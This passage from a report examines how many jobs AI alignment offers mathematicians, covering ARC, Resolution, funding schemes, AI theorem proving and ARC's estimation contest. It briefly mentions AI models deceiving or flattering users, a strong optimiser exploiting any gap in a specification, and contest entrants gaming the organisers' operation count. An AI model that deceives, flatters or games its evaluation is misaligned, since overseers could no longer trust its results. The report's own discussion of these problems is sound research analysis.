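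The top salary rose less than it appears to in the table. The $200,000 includes a 25% bonus for working at one of three hubs. Without it, the maximum was still $160,000, as in January. Job security probably improved more than pay did. In January, Timaeus tied its contracts to grants of six months to a year and could not promise to keep anyone after that. In April, it offered ordinary employment as an alternative.

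The Alignment Research Center (ARC) was already hiring theorists in 2023. It explained in *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers* that its work on heuristic arguments had run into concrete problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, so it needed people with a strong theoretical background more than it had in its previous hiring round. Applicants did not need experience in alignment. The selection process included a three-hour test of mathematics and computer science puzzles. Most recruits would start as visiting researchers for one to three months, and ARC expected to offer about half of them full-time jobs.

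Pay was high, at $150,000 to $400,000 for most people, but there were very few jobs. ARC's theory team had three permanent members, including Paul Christiano, and up to three temporary ones. It paused hiring in January 2024 and expected to resume in the second half of the year. Hardly any other employers were hiring for the same skills.

ARC was recruiting again by late 2025. In *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, a visiting statistical physicist describes a ten-week trial as the usual way to join. The physicist worked on small projects suited to their background and found that daily work at ARC meant arguing about combinatorics problems at a whiteboard. A 2026 listing on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board gives the same salary range as in 2023, so inflation has reduced its value.

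When Christiano returned as executive director in 2026, he expected ARC to grow rapidly in the following months. The first specialist vacancies were for a chief of staff and an engineer to lead the automation of its research. Another round, for researchers, was to follow. Even at ARC, therefore, the number of jobs for mathematicians will grow by less than the total number of staff.

ARC also takes on fellows through MATS. MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)* lists mathematical maturity as essential for them and basic ML engineering as optional, the reverse of what Timaeus wanted in 2024. The mentors include Jacob Hilton, who has a doctorate in set theory, Victor Lecomte, who studied computational complexity, and Michael Winer, a statistical physicist.

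Whether all three count as mathematicians depends partly on convention. Levine warns that mathematicians have marginalised their field before by treating subjects such as complexity theory and cryptography as outside it, and hopes they won't do the same with AI safety. A narrow definition of "mathematician" would exclude much of ARC's staff, although their work is mostly proofs and calculations.

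### Resolution's $160 million

In 2026 several leaders of Timaeus, including Daniel Murfet and Jesse Hoogland, founded Resolution. Their co-founders were Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and two members of AISI's alignment team. Murfet had earlier left a tenured post in pure mathematics to work at Timaeus. The founders argued that no large alignment organisation focused on theory. They conceded that none of the theoretical nonprofits had yet changed how companies train their largest models.

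Resolution's founders want principled reasons to believe that an AI that behaves well in tests will also behave well where nobody can control the conditions. They hope to prove asymptotic guarantees, which are theorems showing that a training method makes unsafe behaviour acceptably rare given enough data and training time. They do not expect to prove that neural networks themselves will behave well, and their proofs would make simplifying assumptions about how the system learns. Experimenters would then try to bring real training closer to those assumptions.

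One such method is debate, in which AI systems argue and a judge picks the winner. A game theorist might prove that the players' best strategies lead to safe answers. That result would be useless if training never reached those strategies, so a learning theorist would need to work out which ones it reaches. The founders' list of promising subjects also includes complexity theory, ARC's heuristic arguments and mechanism design (the study of how to set rules so that self-interested players produce a good outcome). A mathematician with no interest in SLT could therefore find work there.

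Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, will pay Resolution $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on successful hiring and on how much computing Resolution needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The decision took six weeks from the first conversation. The grant is unusually large even for AI safety. FAR.AI, an established research nonprofit, raised a little over $30 million from several funders in all of 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

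The grant has no published end date. If Resolution had 60 staff who each cost $500,000 a year in pay and overheads, the guaranteed $108 million would last about three and a half years. In practice the money would run out sooner, because the founders plan to spend heavily on AI systems that help with the research. The size of the grant is good evidence that a major funder now values alignment theory, but weaker evidence of how many mathematicians the grant will pay for.

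Resolution first aimed for 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. A later job listing on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board, *Operations Staff*, describes an organisation growing to more than 60 people in six months. Resolution promises pay "well above nonprofit and academic norms". *Research Engineer*, on the same board, lists salaries from $141,000 for a junior engineer working remotely to $930,000 for the most senior engineers working in person. If theorists are paid on a similar scale, a professor could move into alignment without a pay cut, which was rarely possible on Timaeus's salaries.

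Resolution and its only funder so far, Coefficient Giving, could still change their plans. Coefficient Giving also supports Timaeus and FAR.AI. Resolution hopes to raise money from others after it has shown results, and it expects new donations to AI safety from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic goes public. Until that money arrives, a decision by Coefficient Giving alone could remove a large part of the demand for alignment theorists.

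### The Alignment Project

The main public source of research grants outside ARIA is the Alignment Project, which AISI leads. In February 2026 it awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries from a fund of about £27 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That averages about £450,000 per project, nearly twice the estimated average for ARIA's theory teams. The Alignment Project gives up to £1 million to a single applicant, and a second round was due to open in the summer.

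Grants of this size can pay for a few researchers for a few years, but not for permanent posts. The Canadian part of the scheme is smaller. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that four projects will receive up to $165,000 a year each. If all four received the full amount, $1 million would last about 18 months.

The fund is open to researchers from many disciplines, and its headline figures do not separate the mathematical projects from the rest, so the 60 should not all be counted as jobs for mathematicians. Two members of the AISI team that ran the fund helped to found Resolution, as did AISI's chief scientist. The two largest new sources of support for theory therefore have separate money but reflect the judgement of some of the same people.

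OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the total, and the project also lists Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among its backers. A university mathematician may therefore be working on alignment with a company's money without being employed by it.

### Recruiting mathematicians

Several programmes now try to attract mathematicians who have never worked on AI. The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute held a six-week Focus Period, 'Mathematical Science of AI Safety', in November and December 2025, saying that many mathematicians wanted to contribute. The Iliad and ODYSSEY conferences bring together researchers who work on alignment theory. Levine points newcomers to the Iliad Intensive, MATS and SPAR, a part-time mentoring programme.

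Levine's survey, published in September 2026, makes the most direct appeal to the profession. It is organized by branch of mathematics, so a probabilist or an algebraist can go straight to familiar material. Levine contrasts "artisanal" mathematicians, who prove theorems by and for people, with "industrial" ones, who use AI to help find and check proofs. He invites both to try being "civic" mathematicians, who choose problems by how much a solution would help humanity steer technology.

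According to Levine, mathematicians contribute most at the start of building an AI system, when someone has to define what it should do and how to measure success. Suppose a company wants its recommendation system to benefit users but measures benefit by the time they spend on the site. Content that leaves people angry or anxious will score well if it keeps them watching. Few of the advertised posts are for defining goals and measures of this kind. Timaeus and ARC mostly want people who can study existing networks.

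The programmes that follow such an invitation are usually short. PIBBSS's *Research Residency 2026* brought researchers to London for six weeks, from 5 January to 13 February, to work on mathematical approaches to alignment. The organisers hoped that participants would then find philanthropic money for their own groups or projects, and were helping them look for it, but this help is useful only if enough funders are interested.

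MATS pays fellows in its winter 2027 programme $6,400 a month from 19 January to 10 April, or about $17,000 in total, and covers housing, meals and travel. It wants people with "deep mathematical maturity" for its theory track, which includes agent foundations, a subject MIRI stopped supporting in 2024. ARC accepts only fellows who might be interested in joining it full-time by September 2027, so its MATS places are closer to a job trial than most fellowships are.

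Jacob Tsimerman, a University of Toronto mathematician who won the Fields Medal in July 2026, wants to recruit established professors. In September he announced the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI), which he co-founded and where he will be scientific director. *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that up to 30 mathematics faculty will spend a semester in the San Francisco Bay Area learning from AI researchers and working with them. Coefficient Giving provided the first $10 million. That would be about $333,000 for each of 30 visitors if it were all spent on one semester, so it can probably fund several semesters.

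MAISI's first full semester starts in January 2027, according to Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*. MAISI will hold seminars and working groups like a university department, but when journal review would slow it down, it will publish lecture notes or blog posts instead. Tsimerman argues for bringing in mathematicians because nobody yet has the right ideas for a safe superintelligence, and mathematicians are comfortable working on problems with no known answer. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen would agree that the ideas are missing, but he doubts that most mathematicians will look for them in the right place.

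Timaeus has a similar scheme that lets tenured faculty contribute while keeping their university jobs. These arrangements reduce the risk for professors, who can go back to their departments if they are disappointed with the field. Such schemes are less helpful to a new mathematics PhD who needs a salary for the next three years.

Resolution won't fill that gap, because it plans to hire experienced researchers rather than people who still need substantial mentoring. Its founders acknowledge that competing for senior staff might reduce opportunities for younger people, and they have asked for suggestions about creating posts like postdoctoral fellowships elsewhere. Such posts matter if mathematics is to return to the field for good, because today's senior researchers mostly learned their judgement in jobs like these.

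### A small part of the field

These figures suggest that the nonprofits have at most a few dozen long-term posts for people who mainly do mathematics. ARC had three permanent theorists in 2023 and now lists five mentors for its MATS fellows, including Christiano. If a third of the 60 people Resolution wants were theorists, that would add about 20. MAISI's 30 visitors would together do about ten years of full-time work in a four-month semester, but none would have a permanent job there. The estimate depends most on the guess about Resolution, which has not published a target for theorists.

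By comparison, one estimate puts the number of people completing AI safety research fellowships in 2026 at 2,000 to 2,500. MATS alone has trained more than 450 researchers, and 80% of those who finished before 2025 now work directly on AI safety or security. Most of them are not mathematicians. A few dozen posts would therefore be a small share of the field even if all were vacant.

Published papers are another measure. Shallow Review's *Theory*, part of a regular survey of technical AI safety, lists 65 papers across nine theoretical agendas. Five of them, or about 8%, are on heuristic explanations, the category that covers ARC's work. Agent foundations has ten, the learning-theoretic agenda has six, and asymptotic guarantees, one of Resolution's interests, has four.

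Those 65 papers can't be used to calculate what share of all alignment research is mathematical. Some theory papers contain little mathematics, such as proposals for how an AI should report problems to its supervisors, and the nine agendas don't include SLT or guaranteed safe AI. Paper counts are also a poor measure of how many people work in an area, since one theorist may spend a year on a proof while another writes three short notes. The count does show that ARC's approach, though much discussed in alignment theory, accounts for a small part even of the theoretical literature.

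Adverts are also a biased record of hiring. An organisation can fill an advertised post with someone from a different background, or not fill it. ARC's trial periods and MATS places can lead to jobs that are never publicly advertised. Since several of Timaeus's leaders and researchers have moved to Resolution, adding up the staff of the two organisations would count some people twice. The trend in pay and stated requirements is more reliable than any total. Between 2024 and 2026, employers began to offer better terms to people whose main skill is proving theorems.

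### Do AI companies attract more mathematicians?

Tsimerman had already taken a job at OpenAI before he announced MAISI. After the Fields Medal ceremony, when someone asked the four winners about their plans, he said he was joining the company. Cohen (2026) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* article *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI* that Tsimerman was taking leave from Toronto to become a researcher at OpenAI. He wants to use the formal language and verification methods of mathematics to evaluate AI's progress and understand its decisions.

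Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) reports that Tsimerman thinks mathematicians can help explain how systems of many AI agents behave and look for proofs that such systems will not act in unintended ways. This work is closer to guaranteed safe AI than to the number theory and geometry that won him the medal. He chose a company because he thinks the best place to work on safety is inside a machine-learning laboratory, according to Nichols (2026) in *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize*. Spektrum's *Zukunft der Mathematik* reported that the decision drew harsh criticism.

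There are signs beyond one famous recruit that mathematicians are moving to AI companies. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes the mathematician Xiaoyu He, who describes academia as "one of the primary sources of human capital for AI labs". The companies can also offer shares that may become very valuable, which Resolution says it will not match. They very probably hire more mathematicians than the nonprofits do, because the nonprofits have so few theory posts, but there is no good public count to confirm this.

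AI companies are much less likely to be hiring more mathematicians for safety. He also points out that AI research has sped up partly because models have become better at mathematics, which gives companies a commercial reason to hire people who can judge and improve that ability. Hiring mathematicians for this purpose does not add to the demand for alignment researchers, and it may make the alignment problem more urgent.

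In October 2026 the Simons Foundation (2026) announced a $15 million effort to help mathematicians adapt to AI, with OpenAI and Anthropic as partners. The programme is 50% larger than MAISI's first grant, but none of the money is for alignment. It will pay mathematicians to evaluate research produced by AI, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026). OpenAI alone had 719 such manuscripts in its repository. OpenAI pledged its $5 million after a backlash from mathematicians, according to the headline of Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026).

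Safety is also a small part of the profession's own plans for AI. Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard on 22 and 23 October 2026 to discuss research in the age of AI. Their five working groups covered subjects such as formal proof and open-source tools, and none was about safety. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) mentions safety in one of its seven main recommendations, as one aim of partnerships with companies and governments. Another recommendation is to prioritise training and funding for students and early-career mathematicians, the group for whom alignment organisations have created the fewest lasting jobs.

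Resolution's founders considered joining an AI company but decided against it, partly because they want to be free to say so loudly if they find only obstacles to alignment. They also think that safety research at the companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental, and that even people hired to try something different tend to get drawn into more urgent work. The founders compete with the companies for staff, so they have an interest in making this argument, but it is consistent with the surveys in which large AI companies most wanted researchers who run experiments. A mathematician on a company's safety team works more closely with the most capable models but may have no time to prove anything about them. Tsimerman took leave instead of resigning, so he can still return to Toronto.

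## What AI that proves theorems does to the demand for mathematicians

Mathematicians who move into alignment now may find that AI can already do much of what they trained for. Some people conclude that alignment groups will need them only briefly, because AI will soon do the mathematics. Others expect mathematical judgement to become more valuable as proofs become easier to produce, since someone still has to choose the problems, write the specifications and check that a result means what it seems to mean.

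AI that proves theorems could make each mathematician's work more valuable while reducing the number of mathematicians needed. Suppose a researcher needs two months to formulate a theorem and check its meaning, and ten months to prove it. If AI eliminates the ten months, the researcher can finish six theorems a year instead of one, and each month of judgement is worth much more. But the field will then need fewer researchers unless demand for theorems rises at least sixfold. Employment therefore depends on how much more theory funders want when it takes less time to produce, and on whether AI can also formulate theorems and check their meaning.

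### What AI can prove

In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that dozens of AI agents had produced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long. The company's staff directed the agents, and the theorem was already known, so the work AI took over was translating an existing argument into a form that a computer can check and finding the errors in it.

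First Proof (2026) is a more controlled test that gives AI systems research problems known to have solutions of at most 12 pages. In October, five systems each had 24 hours to work on ten problems without human help. Thirty experts graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. ProofCouncil, a system built around OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved nine problems for $1,888, while GPT-6 Astra by itself solved seven for $36. Both had solved two fewer in the previous round, at higher cost.

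The graders were less impressed by the writing. A third of ProofCouncil's answers received negative average scores for exposition, and only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers cited earlier work adequately. Fixing these weaknesses is unlikely to employ many mathematicians, because citations had already improved substantially and few employers will pay a mathematician mainly to tidy up proofs. People also chose the problems and knew that each had a short solution, advantages that a researcher in a new field doesn't have.

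Quanta Magazine described another limit in November 2026, in the search for elliptic curves of high rank. A curve's rank measures how rich its supply of rational solutions is. AI-assisted searches had raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32 since August, but they used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. The question that motivates the search, whether ranks can grow without limit, is still open.

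### The conjecture that ARC lost

The most direct evidence from alignment research is a disappointment that ARC reported on 4 December 2026. ARC wants estimators that match random sampling and are also "mechanistic", which it has defined only informally. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to replace that word with a criterion a computer could test.

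The average of n random samples has a squared error proportional to 1/n. The sum of these errors over n = 1, 2, 3 and so on is proportional to 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, which grows without limit but reaches only about 14 after a million terms. An estimator with a slightly smaller error, proportional to 1/(n log² n) for large n, would have a finite total. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always achieves a finite total, which corresponds to a logarithmic speed-up over sampling.

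If that were true, researchers might have been able to find mechanistic estimators just by searching for ones that beat sampling in this sense. The property is purely formal, so AI systems could work on it much more easily than on ARC's informal idea. Quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which spread samples out evenly, were already a difficulty because they often pass the same test without being mechanistic.

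ARC's researchers found estimators with the speed-up for several problems, including estimating the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula. After about six months, as they were about to publish, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a version of the conjecture. The main conjecture is very likely false, although a full disproof might need an extra assumption about which computations are hard.

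The model found the counterexample, which is the part a mathematician would normally be proudest of. ARC's researchers confirmed it with the proof checker Lean, but they had to work out for themselves whether it exploited a loophole in the wording or revealed a real obstacle to their plans, and whether it also threatened the principle of matching sampling. They concluded that the obstacle was real and that the principle survived. They did not write the counterexample up properly, since it mostly closed the line of research. Instead they published a short summary by GPT-6 Astra, which is detailed enough for the same model to reconstruct a counterexample.

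Hilton and colleagues now call the work, which took about a person-year, "a strategic mistake, even ex ante". They think they should have foreseen that AI would soon have a good chance of solving such a formal problem for them. ARC has since put more effort into conceptual work, writing, and infrastructure for using more capable AI.

This supports the first view for proofs, because an organisation that hires people for their mathematics regrets having used them on a well-defined conjecture. It also gives some support to the second view, because the error was in choosing the problem, and ARC now wants its people to do more of the choosing. The episode doesn't show that AI would choose badly, since nobody asked the model which conjecture was worth the effort.

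ARC also relied on a company for the result, using a model that was not public and help from two OpenAI employees. In First Proof's test, a system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 cost about $2,000 in total, and all its answers contained major errors. A theorist outside the AI companies may therefore have good judgement about what to prove but lack the best tools for proving it.

### A contest open to language models

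The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had already set up something close to an experiment on this question. In May 2026 it opened a contest with AIcrowd, a company that runs such competitions, to improve its estimates for random networks. One motive, according to *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, was to find out what language models could do with the problem. Contestants could use the models as much as they liked and did not have to understand the resulting code.

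Each entry was a program that received the weights of a random network and had to estimate the average output of every neuron in the last layer over Gaussian inputs. The organisers compared its estimates with averages over about a billion samples. They changed the networks between rounds (AIcrowd, *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, 2026; *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, 2026).

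| Round | Closing date | Width | Layers | Arithmetic operations per network | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | June | 256 | 8 | 68 billion | None |
| Phase 1 | 31 July | 256 | 32 | 272 billion | $50,000 |
| Phase 2 | 17 October | 1,024 | 16 | 2.2 trillion | $100,000 |

In every round, the budget allowed ordinary sampling to run the network on about 65,000 inputs. A program's score was its mean squared error multiplied by the share of the budget it used, with a minimum share of 10%. Lower scores were better.

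The Alignment Research Center (ARC) set aside $120,000 of the $150,000 in prize money for the best scores and $30,000 for the best ideas, which it judged at its own discretion. ARC most wanted a better understanding of networks, which it could not express as a score. Its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) say that it was less interested in finely tuned constants and opaque code written by language models. Entrants had to disclose their use of AI and label any model-written explanation they had not checked.

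The organisers decide the prizes by rerunning the chosen programs on new networks, according to their reply to marius_binner (2026) in *Phase 1 final evaluation question*. An entrant gave 15 November as the date for announcing the Phase 2 winners, but neither ARC nor AIcrowd appears to have published a list of winners for either phase by early December. The public leaderboards and entrants' own accounts still show which methods did well.

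### Phase 1: sampling in the right directions

The best algorithms in Phase 1 mostly used sampling, but with inputs that entrants had chosen very carefully. ARC had strongly expected the best algorithms to avoid sampling.

Doubling the input of one of these networks doubles its output, so the average over Gaussian inputs is a known constant, about 15.98 at width 256, times the average over all directions. Several teams independently settled on the same 66,048 directions, which come from Kerdock codes, a construction in coding theory. They are 129 sets of 256 perpendicular directions, together with the opposite of each direction. Any two directions from different sets have an inner product of exactly 1/16 or −1/16, so the directions are spread very evenly. For any polynomial of degree five or less, the average over these directions exactly equals the average over all directions.

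An entrant called skibidi toilet (2026) proved in *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations* that the Kerdock directions are close to optimal at degree six. The proof adds up the sixth power of the inner product of each direction with every direction, including itself. A smaller total means a more even spread. Each direction contributes 1 with itself and 1 with its opposite, so the total is at least 2 × 66,048 = 132,096. The Kerdock directions give 132,354, so no other set of the same size that includes the opposite of each direction can improve on this total by more than 0.2%.

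According to *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), another entrant proved a broader bound. For an idealised network of infinite width, no fixed set of at most 66,048 directions can do more than about 0.02% better, even with unequal positive weights. Entrants to a programming contest had thus largely settled a mathematical question within weeks.

The credit is hard to divide between people and models. The security engineer jamesrahenry, who came 133rd of 311 entrants, reports that nearly every late write-up disclosed that AI agents had largely run the experiments while a person directed and audited them. One entrant wrote an 82-page report without opening a code editor during the competition, and wondered whether to call the human role "orchestrator" or "curious sidekick". *Phase 1 write-up* describes an entry in which Claude proposed the experiments, while a person directed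 the research and reviewed the results.

Experiments that took little effort also made it easier to continue in a bad direction. In *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE*, keenanpepper describes training a neural network to predict the averages of other networks, with Claude doing much of the coding and analysis. About ninety experiments went into one central mechanism. Training had left it with almost no effect, although it used 61% of the program's computation. When keenanpepper deleted it as a test, the predictions changed only in the fifth significant figure. The test was simple, but neither keenanpepper nor Claude had suggested it earlier.

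Some successful tricks remain unexplained. Two teams found that multiplying a standard formula's answer by roughly 0.992 reduced its error threefold, and jamesrahenry knew of nobody who could derive the number. Contestants can use such a constant without understanding it, but ARC can't rely on it for a trained network because ARC has no way to know when it will stop working.

### Phase 2: ARC's own method improves

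For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower to give a better chance to cumulant propagation, ARC's method of carrying summary statistics from layer to layer. In an experiment posted by jamesrahenry, a simple analytic method had about the same typical error as ordinary sampling with equal computation at the Phase 1 network size, but only 12% of sampling's error at the Phase 2 size.

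The best account of what followed is *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, a one-person team that was about tenth on the public leaderboard on 10 September. The team's score was 73 times better than that of ARC's example program and more than 200 times better than that of pure sampling. Claude wrote every line of the estimator and the test scripts. 504aldo chose the directions, ran the experiments, read the results and decided what to submit.

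The main obstacle was cost. ARC's published algorithm also tracks third cumulants, which measure how lopsided the distributions are. At width 1,024 a full table of them has about a billion entries. The algorithm avoids storing the table by keeping a separate compressed record of the lopsidedness that each layer adds, but it would still have needed 3.7 times the permitted computation. 504aldo's final version used a quarter of the budget. The savings came from several changes:

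- Rearranging the algebra reduced the large matrix multiplications for each record at each layer from about seven to four, without changing the answer.
- Records from earlier layers became simpler as they passed through the network, so the program could squeeze them into a smaller shared space with little loss of accuracy.
- A known shortcut for multiplying matrices, which replaces eight half-size products with seven, reduced the count further when the program applied it repeatedly.

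Fourth cumulants would have improved the estimates but took too much computation to track. 504aldo found that much of the required information was nearly proportional to the covariances, which the program already had, with one factor per layer. Using this rule halved the error without adding computation. Claude suggested a reason for the pattern, but 504aldo labelled it unchecked and called the question open.

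That question is a good one for a mathematician, since an explanation might show whether the rule also holds in trained networks. But a person working with a language model found the pattern first, by measurement, so the theorist would come in later and do less than in ARC's original paper.

504aldo also published 25 ideas that had failed, with measurements. A search through about 25 papers had produced no usable method, and 504aldo could not work out how the leaders had achieved scores about twice as good. Within days, other people had submitted 13 exact copies of the program, and someone had apparently reduced the resources it used by 7–22%.

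ARC predicted in July that cumulant methods would probably beat quasi-Monte Carlo in the long run, according to AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* (2026). The Phase 2 leaderboard supports this for wide random networks. After ARC's researchers supplied the theory, a measurable target and a network shape on which the theory might work, entrants and their models made fast progress on the algorithm. The work did not cover trained networks, and ARC still lacks a theory of the structure that training adds.

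### Keeping score

The contest also showed that specifications are hard to get right. The organisers had to count arithmetic operations fairly, and entrants kept finding gaps in the count. One entrant found an operation whose additions were not counted, which roughly doubled the available budget, and reported it after using it in a top-ten entry. For most of Phase 1, the two best public scores were about a thousand times better than any published technique could produce. Other entrants measured what was mathematically possible and concluded that the scores could not be genuine. The organisers eventually removed those scores.

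In Phase 1 a program could do calculations outside the official counter, but their running time counted against it. Phase 2 banned this and a long list of ways to do it. Automatic checks examined every entry, AI agents could help examine suspicious ones, and a person decided the remaining cases.

Proponents of guaranteed safe AI face the same difficulty on a larger scale, because a strong optimiser will exploit any gap in a specification. But closing these gaps mostly took knowledge of software, though entrants used mathematics to work out which scores were too good to be true. If checking becomes the scarce skill, much of the resulting demand may be for engineers.

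The contest also didn't require mathematical training, so under a strict definition of demand, its $150,000 counts only to the extent that mathematicians had an advantage in winning it. The theorems about Kerdock directions suggest that mathematical knowledge helped, though AI had made that knowledge much easier for other people to use.

### What employers are doing

Timaeus said in April 2026 that verification and supervision had replaced execution as its bottleneck. It was hiring scientists at the time, including theorists, which fits the view that AI makes their judgement more useful. ARC decided to advertise for an automation lead before its next round of researchers, and it could be preparing either to give each theorist more help or to manage with fewer of them.

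AI could soon take over most of the problems that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes as ready for outsiders. Michael Winer of ARC suggested in June that one academic might extend ARC's estimates to transformers while another worked on Turing machines, the standard abstract model of a computer. Each task has a clear measure of success, and a university mathematician who takes one on in 2027 may face the same competition from AI that ended ARC's conjecture.

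Problems can also move into this category. Winer wrote that in a few months the question of how to handle real data had gone from one ARC did not know how to approach to a series of bounded technical questions. AI has not yet visibly taken over the work of breaking problems down in this way, but each time people succeed at it, AI has more questions to work on.

Winer's example of a neglected problem is how to define good behaviour. Part of the problem is how to reward an AI for making the world better by the user's eventual judgement, without rewarding it for influencing that judgement. Progress requires a strong grasp of ARC's methods and a decent knowledge of alignment in general, and Winer says that few people have both. A new recruit with a doctorate in probability would have neither at first. This work could provide lasting jobs, but only for mathematicians willing to learn a lot outside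 mathematics.

AI is replacing experimental researchers as well as theorists. In the Anthropic experiment, AI agents outdid experienced researchers at reducing deception. The experiment also covered nine other faults, such as flattering users. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports that the agents tested each training method in about half an hour on a single processor, while the 28 researchers had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve the results.

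Eight hours is a short time for a person to develop a training method, so the comparison somewhat favors the agents. Chen and colleagues also chose faults that public benchmarks can measure. They distinguished these from problems such as finding information a model has learned but leaves out of its answers, where flawed human judgement could let an AI's errors pass. In mathematics, AI has also advanced fastest where a benchmark or a proof checker can grade its work, so AI progress is not a clear reason for an alignment group to prefer engineers to mathematicians, or the reverse.

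Mathematicians usually learn to judge which problems matter by spending years on proofs, including proofs that fail. If employers give those proofs to AI and recruit only people who already have this judgement, they will save money at first but eventually have fewer such people to recruit.

### Money for theory and fear for jobs

Yudhister Kumar argued in May 2026 that AI help with theory favours safety and is underfunded. ARC's contest gives some support to the claim about funding, because $150,000 in prizes, less than the salary of many ARC researchers, attracted hundreds of entrants and produced substantial improvements to ARC's algorithm. The claim about safety is less certain, because people who want to make AI more capable can use the same models. Safety research would gain more than capabilities research only if it had more good problems that could be stated exactly, and several of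 ARC's most important problems have not yet been stated that way.

Some of any new money for AI-assisted theory would go to computing and to the engineers who run the systems rather than to mathematicians. ProofCouncil cost about 50 times as much as GPT-6 Astra alone and solved two more problems. First Proof reports concern that the cost of computing may become a barrier to basic research in mathematics.

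Many mathematicians fear for their work, which gives them a reason to consider alignment, especially if they expect universities to hire fewer people. This fear may help fill workshops and fellowships, but it adds applicants without creating any posts. Security engineers and other outsiders who can now do serious mathematics with a language model also add to the supply of applicants.
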